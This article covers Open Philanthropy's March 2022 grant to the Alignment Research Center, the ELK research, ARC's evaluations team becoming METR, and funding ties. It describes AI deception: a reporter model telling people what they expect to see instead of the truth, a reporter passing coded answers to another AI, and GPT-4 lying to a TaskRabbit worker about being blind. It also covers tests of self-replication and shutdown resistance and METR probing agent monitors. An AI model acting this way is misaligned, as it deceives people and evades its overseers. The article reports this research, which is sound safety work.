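# Open Philanthropy's 2022 general support grant to the Alignment Research Center

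## What did Open Philanthropy give, and on what terms?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend them to do. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, founded it in April 2021. In March 2022 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $265,000 to ARC for general support, meaning that ARC could spend the money on any part of its charitable work. (ARC has no connection with the ARC Prize and its ARC-AGI benchmark, or with the Arc Institute, a scientific research organisation that happened to receive general support from the same source in the same month.)

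Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities to the public, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became a separate organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). On 18 November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving. In its press release, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014.

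Open Philanthropy's staff investigate possible grantees and choose which to support, and a donor, most often Good Ventures, then pays. This is why Open Philanthropy says it "recommended" a grant where another foundation would say it made one. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists the ARC grant with the same amount and an award date of March 2022, so Good Ventures almost certainly paid it.

### The grant page

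The public page for the grant is three sentences long. The first gives the amount and purpose. The second describes ARC as an organisation developing alignment strategies that industry can adopt today and that scale to future machine learning systems. The third places the grant within Open Philanthropy's focus area of potential risks from advanced AI.

By that description, AI companies must be able to use the strategy on the models they already train, and it must keep working as models become larger and more capable. *ARC is hiring!*, the Alignment Research Center's December 2021 recruitment post, stated the second requirement more strongly. The staff wanted strategies that would work however far developers scaled machine learning and however the resulting models worked inside. The grant page describes ARC's goal in nearly the same words as ARC's own account of its mission, which Cause IQ's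 *Alignment Research Center* profile reproduces and which has the strategy "scaling gracefully to future ML systems". The page does not assess how likely ARC was to succeed.

Open Philanthropy also did not give its reasons for the grant, the period the money was to cover, any milestones or the results it expected. It disclosed more about some other grants. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)* lists a two-year term for a second general support grant. When Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million for OpenAI, it published a summary of its reasoning and explained that it was writing about that grant largely because of its size and unusual structure.

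The ARC page was normal for its time. In *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky (2016) announced that the organisation had stopped writing in detail about every grant. Part of the reason was the time it took. The case for many grants had come to depend on long conversations with experts, and Karnofsky had spent more than 70 hours on two blog posts that only outlined why AI risk deserved philanthropic money. He also thought some readers would find the funder alarmist about AI risk and others would find it overconfident.

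Karnofsky also said that programme officers used to write a single document both to argue for a grant internally and to explain it to the public, but that by 2016 they wrote only the internal one and other staff produced the public text. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* describes the later routine, in which the communications team drafts a description after the grant is approved, the grant investigator (the staff member who examined the proposal) approves it, and the grantee may get a chance to correct it. Any case made for funding ARC would therefore be in an internal file. The lack of reasons on the ARC page reflects how Open Philanthropy publishes grants, and an outsider can't infer from it how carefully Open Philanthropy looked at ARC.

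Short write-ups were common even for Open Philanthropy's largest grants. Of the 30 largest, 23 had a main text of one paragraph, according to *Should the main text of the write-ups of Open Philanthropy's large grants ...*, a later post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Its author wanted longer explanations, at least for grants of $1 million or more, but ARC's grant was well under that amount.

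Open Philanthropy could also publish a grant page some time after the award, because of a backlog or because the grantee asked for time. Later citations date the ARC page to 14 June 2022, about three months after the award. That date is consistent with a 3 July 2022 edit to the EA Forum wiki, which put ARC's funding from Open Philanthropy at over $260,000.

### ARC in early 2022

ARC had barely started at the time of the award. Its research staff consisted of Christiano and Mark Xu, who said in the recruitment post that they hoped to hire one or two more researchers in early 2022, at full-time salaries of $150,000 to $400,000 a year. The grant was therefore roughly equal to one researcher's annual pay. A reader commenting on a copy of the post on the EA Forum asked where ARC got its funding and guessed that it came from Open Philanthropy. The grant page, which appeared the following June,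 confirmed the guess.

ARC's status as a tax-exempt charity was also new. Holdings' *Alignment Research Center* profile, drawn from official records, dates the tax authority's ruling to March 2022, the same month as the award. The two events may be linked, since an American private foundation must do extra paperwork when it funds an organization without charitable status, but no published document connects them.

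The $265,000 was for general support, so ARC was free to spend it on salaries, rent, prizes or lawyers, and to change its research plans without asking. A funder giving general support trusts an organisation and the people who run it to use the money well, whereas a project grant pays for a specific piece of work. Open Philanthropy was also making project grants at the time. In April 2022 it recommended about $16.6 million for alignment projects working with deep learning systems. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists the recipients by research direction, such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

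Because the grant was for general support, it would be inaccurate to call it a grant "for" eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training an AI model to report what it knows even where people cannot check the answer. Open Philanthropy very probably had ELK in mind, since it was ARC's main subject in early 2022 and ARC described itself as an organisation focused on theoretical research, but this likely motive was not a condition of the grant. Calling it a grant "for" evaluations, meaning tests of AI models for dangerous abilities, would be even less accurate, because ARC built its evaluations team only later.

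ARC's accounts also suggest that the grant was unrestricted. A US charity must report its finances each year on Form 990, separating net assets that donors have restricted to a particular purpose from those they have not. Siviq, a website that republishes these returns, lists ARC's net assets at the end of 2022 as $3,345,693 without donor restrictions and $17,457 with them. More than 99% of ARC's net assets were therefore in a common pool, not separated by donor. Cause IQ lists $1,846,000 from the charity Founders Pledge as support for ARC's evaluations team, whereas Open Philanthropy did not earmark its March 2022 grant for a particular team.

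### Ties between Open Philanthropy and ARC

Karnofsky was co-head of Open Philanthropy when it recommended the grant, and he was also on ARC's board. ARC disclosed his board seat in *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, the results of a prize contest for ideas about ELK. ARC wrote that the judges would have awarded him $15,000 for his proposals, but that his seat made him ineligible. Only one of the awards they made was larger.

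ARC's 2022 return, as summarised on Give Freely's *Alignment Research Center* page, lists three unpaid directors: Christiano, who was president; Karnofsky, who was also an officer; and Daniel Dewey, who had been on Open Philanthropy's AI staff. Karnofsky left the board in April 2023, according to the following year's return on Siviq, so he was a director when Open Philanthropy recommended both of its 2022 grants.

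Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, was another link. She co-wrote ARC's first report, on ELK, with Christiano and Xu, published in December 2021. She was also engaged to Christiano, according to a passage by the essayist Scott Alexander quoted in Scene Wiki's *Ajeya Cotra* entry. Her work at that point was research. She later led Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety programme, in 2024, according to *Ajeya Cotra*, her staff profile at METR, the nonprofit that ARC's evaluations team became. No public source shows that she helped decide on the March 2022 grant.

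Under Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, grant investigators must report relevant relationships internally, and the people who approve grants must consider them before deciding. A summary of its wider conflict-of-interest policy, online in 2025, gives the example of a staff member whose spouse is an executive at a grantee. Investigators must keep a list of their close relationships, including romantic partners and friends, and update it at least once a year. Open Philanthropy's lawyers then choose a remedy, which can range from telling the other approvers, to bringing in an independent reviewer, to taking the investigator off the grant. Their choice depends partly on whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available. The policy in force in March 2022 may have differed.

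The public record doesn't show whether anyone applied these rules to ARC. The grant page lists no disclosure, recusal or investigator's name. This follows from a general policy. Since August 2017, Open Philanthropy has mostly kept relationship disclosures out of its public write-ups to protect the privacy of staff and grantees, and it has removed most of the old ones. Under its earlier practice, Open Philanthropy disclosed on its OpenAI page that Christiano, then at OpenAI, was one of its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky.

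The grant raises a concern about independence even if everyone acted in good faith. One of the two people running the funder also owed a legal duty to the grantee, and an analyst on the funder's staff was engaged to the grantee's founder. A proposal from friends may get an easier hearing than the same proposal from strangers, and a small research group may hesitate to criticise people who both fund it and sit on its board. Neither Karnofsky nor Christiano stood to draw pay from the grant, which eases the concern somewhat, but loyalty could still affect people's judgement, and that is harder to audit than payments.

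Open Philanthropy's answer is that its investigators have deep experience and strong connections in their fields, and that refusing every grant with a personal connection would mean passing over some of its best opportunities. In alignment research in 2022 that was a reasonable position. Few people worked on the subject, and those able to assess ARC's plans were likely to know its staff. Karnofsky's contest entries are a fair illustration. He understood ARC's central problem well enough to write proposals that its researchers thought worth $15,000, which is more than most heads of foundations could manage with a grantee's work. (The researchers were, admittedly, grading one of their own directors.)

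This is a good argument for funding people one knows, but a much weaker one for leaving the connection off the grant page. ARC had already announced Karnofsky's seat on its own website by the time the page appeared, so adding a sentence about it would not have compromised anyone's privacy.

In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, which explained why he was leaving Open Philanthropy in 2024, Karnofsky wrote that he was no longer much involved in grantmaking and that confusion about this did harm, especially as he was married to the president of a major AI company. The funder's public rules have also tightened. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* now has a section, absent from the 2025 summary, that generally discourages staff from joining the boards of grantees or potential grantees, because a director's duties of loyalty and confidentiality can clash with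 a grantmaker's job. It suggests that staff attend as observers or send detailed feedback instead.

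## What was ARC's theory work, and what became of it?

At the time of the grant, ARC's research centred on ELK, a problem that *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) had set out three months earlier. People judge an AI system by the results they can see. A capable enough system might produce bad results that look good, and the only evidence that they are bad might be inside the system's computation.

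### The vault and the two reporters

Christiano and colleagues used the example of a diamond in a vault. An AI system operates the vault's machinery, often in combinations too complicated for the owners to follow. The system relies on a neural network, called the predictor, that predicts what the camera would record next, given the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. People rate samples of predicted footage, developers train a model to imitate the ratings, and the system carries out actions whose predicted footage the model rates highly.

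Different actions can lead to the same footage of a diamond on its pedestal, either because the diamond is safe or because a thief has put a screen in front of the camera. To predict the footage correctly in the second case, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its internal computation, and this is the latent knowledge. Extra cameras might help for a while, but ARC did not want safety to depend on installing sensors faster than a powerful system could find ways around them.

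Developers could instead add a reporter, a part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train it on easy clips, where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it stayed truthful on hard ones. This training could produce either of two reporters. A "direct translator" finds the predictor's representation of where the diamond is and puts it into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer.

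Suppose the developers use 1,000 clips and people label every one correctly. The direct translator scores 1,000 because it reports the facts. The human simulator also scores 1,000, because on these clips people's beliefs match the facts. Training based only on the score can't distinguish between them. In clip 1,001, the thief has tampered with the camera and taken the diamond, so the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". Adding that clip to the training set would not help, because the people labelling it would also answer "yes".

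Labelling mistakes make the problem worse by favoring the human simulator. If people got 10 of the 1,000 labels wrong, the direct translator would score 990, while the human simulator would copy the mistakes and score 1,000.

### Proposing an algorithm and breaking it

ARC's researchers worked on the problem as a game in which they played both a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a way of training the reporter. The breaker then describes a possible, but not necessarily likely, situation in which that training would produce a dishonest reporter. The breaker must also show that the model understood a plain question and gave a clearly wrong answer despite having the right information. If the breaker succeeds, the builder has to propose something else.

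One of the builder's ideas was to penalise complicated reporters. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, whereas a direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones, so the penalty ought to favour the direct translator. The breaker's counterexample was a much bigger predictor, which requires a bigger dictionary but not a bigger model of human reasoning. If the predictor represents the room as atoms, picking out "the diamond" could be more complicated than imitating a person.

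The builder also proposed penalising reporters that rely on late steps in the predictor's computation. A human simulator needs the predicted footage, which the predictor computes last, while a direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed where the diamond is. The breaker imagined a thief who first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond, and who will steal the real one only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the theft is still undecided. A reporter that answers "safe" at that point finishes earlier than an honest one, so the penalty favours it.

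Christiano and colleagues insisted on a method that would survive every conceivable case because they feared that one suited to human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to find another. They also expected to work faster this way, since they could reject an idea on paper without waiting for an experiment. Karnofsky (2022), in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, liked this approach for a similar reason. He thought alignment theory had few ways to check whether an insight mattered, so researchers could easily spend years on what he called "fake progress".

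Karnofsky published that post two months before the grant, and it is the closest thing to a public case for ARC from one of Open Philanthropy's heads. He argued that plenty of money and talent was available to reduce AI risk, but that nobody knew how hard alignment would be or which well-defined research would help. He thought work like ARC's might remove that obstacle. He also wrote that it was unclear how much the problem in the ELK report would matter in practice.

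One reader, commenting on *Prizes for ELK proposals* on the discussion site LessWrong, argued that part of ELK was fundamentally impossible because some facts are beyond any sensor that people could build and understand. The ELK report already contained an answer. ARC was asking only about facts that the predictor already represents, so there should be an honest way to read them out even if no sensor could confirm the result. The difficulty is in finding it through training. Christiano and colleagues would also have counted it as a result if the breaker had found a case that defeated every algorithm they could think of and made them doubt that ELK was possible at all.

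Another reader asked whether a person could inspect several reporters and pick the honest one. ARC replied that it would consider the problem more or less solved if someone could, but that how to tell which reporter was honest remained unsolved.

These are good answers to the charge of impossibility, but the method still meant that ARC could reject an idea that would have worked on the systems companies actually build. ARC also ruled out any solution that needed much more computing power than ordinary training, because it expected less careful developers to outcompete anyone who used one. Christiano and colleagues, whose own aim was narrower and harder, accepted that even some of the simplest approaches they had rejected would probably be useful in practice.

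### The prize contest

In January 2022 ARC invited the public to submit proposals of their own. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for any proposal that survived all the counterexamples published so far, even if ARC could then break it with a new one. The maximum prize, $50,000, was for an idea that ARC had not considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new insight to defeat. According to Karnofsky, the contest was mostly a way to find researchers ARC might hire.

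ARC received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* list 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The 32 prizes averaged just under $8,000, and nobody won the $50,000 maximum. ARC was pleased with the number and quality of the entries but had underestimated how many people would arrive at ideas it had already considered.

The most common type of winning proposal rewarded the reporter when its answers helped a second AI with some task, since true answers ought to be more useful than a person's guesses. ARC's counterexample was a reporter that passes information in code. It could give made-up answers about things people cannot check, such as events on the dark side of the Moon, and the second AI could learn to decode them. ARC had a counterexample for each of the main types of proposal, so the contest ended without a solution.

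No source connects the grant to the prizes, although the $274,000 prize total is close to the $265,000 that Open Philanthropy gave and the two announcements came at about the same time. ARC did not name a funder in the contest rules or the results, and Open Philanthropy did not mention the contest on the grant page. ARC had also promised the prizes two months before Open Philanthropy awarded the grant. Some of the grant may have gone on prizes, but the similar amounts are not evidence that it did.

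One of the winners was Jacob Hilton, who later led ARC. EleutherAI, another AI research group, also took up the problem as a project. Its *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* says ELK seems to capture a core difficulty in alignment.

### From honest reporters to explanations

Christiano and colleagues had hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards solving ELK or towards understanding why it was hard. In November 2022 ARC published a different open problem, which it described on its website as central to its approach to ELK.

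The vault example shows how the two are related. In the first 1,000 clips, the diamond appears on screen because it is there, and in clip 1,001 it appears for some other reason. If researchers could explain why the predictor normally expects to see a diamond, a program could check whether the same explanation holds for a new clip. ARC called this mechanistic anomaly detection. It requires explanations of a neural network's behavior that a computer can use. Mathematical proof is too demanding a standard for a large network, and tests cover only the inputs that someone has tried.

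In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) looked for something in between, starting from a shortcut that mathematicians use. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. To estimate how often x and x + 2 are both prime, someone who knows of no connection between the two events can treat them as independent and multiply their probabilities, which gives 1/(ln N)². There should then be about N/(ln N)² such pairs up to N, and infinitely many in all, though nobody had proved that when the paper came out.

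The same reasoning gives the same estimate for x and x + 1 both being prime, but here the estimate is badly wrong. One of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only neighbours that are both prime. Such an estimate is a best guess that has to change when somebody points out a connection.

Christiano and colleagues wanted a general procedure for making and revising such guesses. They called it a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. They listed six properties it should have. For example, the estimate for a sum should equal the sum of the estimates, and an irrelevant argument should not change the estimate. They knew of no estimator with all six. A follow-up, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), explored a further requirement, that an estimator should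 not be able to predict its own errors.

### Beating random sampling

In April 2024 Christiano left to become head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and Hilton led ARC in his absence. The following year ARC adopted a goal that was easier to measure. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes the goal as estimating a network's average behaviour at least as accurately as running it on random inputs would, using the same amount of computing.

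Their example was a model that causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of all three is one in 10¹⁸, so a tester would need about 10¹⁸ random inputs to measure it. Someone who knew about the three conditions could measure each probability separately, using about three million inputs in total, and multiply the results. A program would read the explanations ARC is looking for, which might be as large and as baffling as the network itself. ARC does not expect people to be able to read them, whereas most interpretability research tries to give people a partial understanding.

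In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) reached the goal for one simple kind of network, a wide multilayer perceptron (MLP) with random weights. An MLP consists of layers of units, each of which adds up weighted inputs and applies a fixed function to the total. The researchers did not train the networks. They estimated each network's average output over random inputs drawn from a bell curve.

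A single unit shows why calculation can be more accurate than sampling. The usual function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If the total going into it follows a standard bell curve, calculus gives an average output of 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging 10,000 random samples would typically miss by about 0.006.

A whole network is harder, because after the first layer the values no longer follow a bell curve exactly and are correlated with one another. Wu and colleagues' algorithm never runs the network on an input. It carries a statistical summary of all possible inputs through the network:

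1. It starts from the known distribution of the inputs.
2. Where the network multiplies values by its weights, the algorithm updates the summary to match.
3. Where the network applies ReLU, the algorithm replaces the function with a series of polynomials, works out the new summary and drops the smallest terms.
4. At the last layer, it reads off the average.

The summary consists of numbers called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher-order ones measure how far the values depart from a bell curve. Tracking more orders takes more computing but reduces the error. With n units per layer and cumulants up to order K, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the layers get wider.

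Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks of width n with a fixed number of layers, reaching a mean squared error of ε² takes time proportional to n/ε² with their method and n²/ε² with sampling, so their method is faster by a factor of about n once the network is wide enough. The proof applies to polynomial activation functions when the target error is small. It does not cover ReLU, which they used in their main experiments. In networks with 256 units per layer and four hidden layers, the best versions of the method sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The advantage was about 1,000-fold with two hidden layers. With eight, the version that tracked fourth-order cumulants began to do worse than sampling.

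The most important result for safety concerns rare events. The researchers changed the last function so that it output 1 when its input exceeded 3, and 0 otherwise. Sampling 5,695 inputs gives almost no information about an event much rarer than 1 in 5,695. With a similar amount of computing, ARC's method kept its relative error below 30% for events 100 times rarer. A rare but disastrous behaviour may never occur during ordinary training, and so never be penalised, but developers who could calculate its probability could still train against it.

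However, an untrained network does nothing useful. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction. The next step would be to update the estimate each time training changes the network, which ARC expects to be much harder. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train one small network to imitate another. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than the usual method. Their code often takes longer to run than sampling, despite doing less arithmetic, because they have not optimised it.

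ARC has since invited outsiders to improve the algorithms, in a contest with a prize pool of at least $100,000 (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). This contest should be easier to judge than the 2022 contest, since entrants are trying to improve on an existing estimate.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher's frank personal account from June 2026, describes the gaps in the work. ARC did not fully understand any non-trivial case in which a network's structure explains its surprising behaviour, and the researcher wrote that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". Mechanistic anomaly detection, the part of the plan closest to ELK, was mostly on hold. The researcher could not explain how it would work and doubted that anyone else at ARC could.

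### Christiano's return

Christiano returned as executive director in August 2026, and Hilton stayed on as vice-president of research. Christiano still spends one day a week at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute. He described ARC's plan as depending on two bets.

The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, even when the program is a neural network with trillions of parameters. Christiano thinks this is very likely. Mathematicians and physicists have nearly always explained surprising results eventually, and he sees neural networks as more complicated than other computations but not fundamentally different. The second, which he thinks is less than 50% likely, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour was. If that is true, an automated search could build explanations much as training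 builds networks.

He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He estimates that the next few years of work might reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He considers that an exceptional return for a group of ARC's size.

Christiano's case depends on whether other alignment methods keep working. He guesses a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and he sees ARC as the most promising single backup. One reader objected that developers have not aligned today's models, so it makes little sense to talk about current methods continuing to work. Christiano replied that by "break down" he meant that nobody could use the methods to get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over.

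In the same reply, he gave what he considers one of the main arguments against a project like ARC. Existing methods may well be good enough in principle, but an AI takeover may still happen because developers apply them badly. In that case, researchers would do more good by helping developers apply them properly than by working on a backup.

Christiano also thinks that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant chance this will be clear within 6 to 12 months (between February and August 2027). ARC set itself a similar deadline in 2021 and did not solve ELK in time, but its progress is now easier to check by testing whether its methods can match random sampling on trained networks.

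## How did ARC's evaluations team become METR?

In 2022 ARC also began testing AI models that companies had already built. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, joined ARC that year to start a team for this work. The team, named ARC Evals, later became a separate nonprofit, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research).

### Before or after the grant?

The earliest dated record of the project is from 19 July 2022, four months after Open Philanthropy's award. In *Help ARC evaluate capabilities of current language models (still need people)*, Barnes (2022) offered $50 an hour to between 3 and 10 new contractors. She already had three or four contractors and interns, so the work must have started somewhat earlier.

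The exact month the evaluations team started is unclear, but after March 2022 seems more likely. In December 2021, ARC's only research staff were Christiano and Xu, and Barnes still called her team new when she advertised for permanent staff on 9 September 2022. METR counts 2023 as its first full year of operation.

Barnes reported to Christiano, and Karnofsky advised the project while he was still co-head of Open Philanthropy and a director of ARC. Karnofsky therefore knew the evaluations work at first hand by the autumn of 2022, but this does not show whether he knew of any plan for it in March.

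### What the team was testing for

In *34 - AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, Barnes told the podcast host Daniel Filan (2024) that an evaluation, in her sense, starts from a scenario in which an AI system could cause a catastrophe. Testers work out what the model would have to do in that scenario, then turn those activities into tasks they can run safely and repeatedly. An ordinary benchmark is usually a fixed set of questions, and a good score may have little to do with how dangerous the model is. Exam results, for example, predict job performance much better for people than for models.

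The team focused on autonomous replication and adaptation, meaning a model's ability to gain money and computing power, copy itself, cope with new obstacles and become hard to shut down. Barnes argued that testers should look for this ability first, because a model that could gather resources and coordinate its copies could do serious damage with less skill than a model confined to one conversation. She didn't think most of the risk necessarily came from this ability.

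She also thought that tests would stop being reassuring once a model could do these things. Suppose evaluators spend a month trying to get a model to design a weapon and fail. A model with a lot of money and many copies of itself could work on the problem for far longer, so the evaluators' failure would no longer be good evidence that it couldn't succeed.

Much of this testing was manual in 2022. Contractors simulated the outside world, as in a text-based game, while the model tried to earn money and copy itself. At each turn the model suggested several actions, and either a person or the model picked one. The contractors also looked for steps that seemed both essential to gaining power and too hard for current models, however well they were prompted. Others then argued that the model could avoid the step or complete it with help. If these arguments failed, the step was some evidence of a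 real barrier.

Failures were hard to interpret. A research engineer from Anthropic scored zero on one of the team's later tasks after spending all the available time on an ambitious idea that did not work. Barnes said a task might work on a researcher's laptop but be impossible for the model because a website blocks traffic from the data centre running the model's code.

### GPT-4 and Claude in 2023

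OpenAI gave ARC early access to several versions of GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, and the team also tested Anthropic's Claude. The team assessed whether GPT-4 could make plans, acquire resources, copy itself, stay hidden on a server and carry out phishing attacks. Barnes wrote on 19 March 2023 that ARC had concluded that the versions it had tested did not appear capable of replicating autonomously and becoming hard to shut down.

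ARC could not fine-tune GPT-4, or train it further, for the tasks. Critics thought this substantially weakened the result, since extra training might have brought out abilities that prompting did not. More than a year later, Barnes told Filan that she still could not completely rule out some trick that would make GPT-4 far more capable. But the team had forecast how quickly the public would get GPT-4 to do things ARC had thought it couldn't, and there were fewer such surprises than it had expected.

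One episode from these tests became famous. GPT-4 had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and did so through a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to be a person with impaired vision. ARC had set the task and a researcher was supervising, although headlines gave the impression that an AI system had hired and deceived someone on its own initiative. GPT-4 did produce the lie, which is worth knowing, but the episode is poor evidence that it could have operated alone, and ARC's overall finding was that it could not.

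The team later built four agents by connecting GPT-4 and Claude to software that let them take actions, write out their reasoning and split up tasks. It gave the agents 12 tasks, from finding information in a set of files to carrying out a complete phishing attack. All four failed to count the dogs in an image, although the team had seen other agents solve that task or come close. Each agent had only one attempt at a task, and the team was mainly demonstrating a testing method, so a failure did not prove that the underlying model was incapable.

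METR used to list finding new cybersecurity flaws among the things AI systems would probably be able to do one day. It has since removed the item because AI systems can already do it.

### Turning results into commitments

A test is of little use if a company can ignore a bad result, so from late 2022 Christiano, Barnes and their colleague Hjalmar Wijk worked on what AI companies should promise to do when a test goes badly. This work led to responsible scaling policies, in which a company says what model abilities would make it stop building more powerful models until it has adequate safeguards.

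The team first considered one standard for every company. Barnes told Filan that it would have needed either many complicated exceptions or rules much stricter than necessary, because the same safeguard could cost one company far more than another. For example, Google already had teams handling highly protected data, while OpenAI would have had to create them. The team decided to let each company set its own limits and to rely on outside pressure to improve them.

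Anthropic, which had developed some of the ideas independently, published the first such policy, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. Barnes thought Anthropic's policy was fairly clear about when the company would stop. She thought OpenAI's section on security read more like a promise to have good security than a commitment to halt without it. She was not a neutral judge of Anthropic's policy, because she had been more involved with it than with the others.

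### The separation from ARC

On 4 December 2023, ARC Evals announced that it was becoming a standalone nonprofit called METR. METR's *Paul Christiano* profile describes the organization as having been "incubated as a project of ARC". The two teams had been mostly separate from the beginning. The theorists needed little more than salaries and time, while the evaluators needed engineers, contractors and the cooperation of AI companies. These different needs probably made separation attractive to both teams.

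The transition took several months. ARC's 2024 tax return, as reproduced by Siviq, dates its completion to May 2024. Some people were paid by both organisations that year. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* lists $172,737 for Barnes from METR and $75,637 from a related organisation, with a similar split for Wijk and four others. One of them, Kyle Scott, was treasurer and secretary of both nonprofits. ARC's return lists the same two amounts for him with the sources reversed, which identifies the related organisation as ARC.

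Emma Abele became METR's executive director in April 2024, and Barnes moved to head of research. Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc* profile lists Abele, Barnes and Rajiv Dattani, the chief operating officer, as board members. Christiano served on METR's board and as a technical adviser but is no longer affiliated with it.

According to its 2024 return, ARC gave METR $4,553,935, about half of everything ARC spent that year. The return lists no other grant recipient and gives the purpose as "Program Spin-off". Kindora, a website that profiles grantmakers, also lists METR as the recipient of the full amount.

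The return's entry for METR is slightly smaller, at $4,477,169. The $76,766 difference is almost certainly equipment. ARC began the year with equipment worth $96,644, wrote off $19,744 in depreciation and ended with $134, which leaves exactly $76,766 unaccounted for. METR therefore seems to have received the team's computers and furniture, or similar items, as well as money.

METR reported revenue of $13,639,155 and spending of $8,234,524 for 2024. Its net assets at the end of the year equalled its surplus for the year, $5,404,631, so it started with no net assets, and the transfer from ARC must have counted as revenue. The transfer therefore made up about a third of METR's first-year revenue. Without it, METR would still have taken in about $9.1 million, more than it spent.

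### Who pays for METR?

ARC Evals was already raising its own money before the separation. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, reported that the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy had recommended $220,000 for the team, and thought in July 2023 that the team could use millions more over the next 18 months. The first very large sum came from the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. METR announced the award, made jointly to METR and the research institute RAND, in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), and said it would use the money to test how well AI systems can act as autonomous agents.

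METR's listed supporters now include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, Britain's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, although they give it significant free use of their models.

METR's rules on donations have become stricter. In an earlier fundraising note, Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, provided they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it can no longer accept donations made or directed by employees of companies building the most advanced models. Barnes acknowledged that free access also creates a conflicting incentive, since METR's work would be much harder if a company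 withdrew that access.

Neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving is on METR's list. The list ends with thanks to "many others", so a small grant from Open Philanthropy is possible, but METR would probably have named it if it had been a major supporter. METR doesn't explain the absence. One plausible explanation is a conflict of interest, since METR assesses Anthropic, and Anthropic's president is married to Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy for years. Open Philanthropy may still have indirectly funded some of the team's early work, because ARC could spend its general support on evaluations.

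Some of the personal ties have continued. Cotra, formerly of Open Philanthropy, is now on METR's technical staff. METR's *Holden Karnofsky* profile listed him as an unpaid adviser and disclosed his marriage and his financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife.

### Assessing Anthropic

METR's early tests had no official standing. Barnes told Filan that the team gave advice and offered companies a "practice run" of what an outside evaluation could look like, and that it had never had power over whether a company released a model. METR still has no such power, but it now examines companies' own safety arguments as well as their models.

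In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a risk report by Anthropic and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked one way AI could substantially accelerate AI research.

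METR later addressed acceleration directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its general view, as given in the title of another of its publications, is that the abilities models need for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

METR also studies how companies use AI agents in their own work. It has looked for weaknesses in the internal systems OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor these agents. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's pilot assessment of the risks from misaligned agents inside AI companies. This work goes well beyond the pre-release testing ARC did on GPT-4, but it still depends on companies agreeing to take part.

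## Who else paid for ARC, and how large was Open Philanthropy's share?

Open Philanthropy's March 2022 grant supplied about 6% of ARC's revenue for that year. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, made the largest publicly known gift of 2022, which was eight times the size of Open Philanthropy's grant. The FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave $1.25 million, which ARC later returned.

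### The known gifts

| Date | Donor | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $265,000 | Paid; general support |
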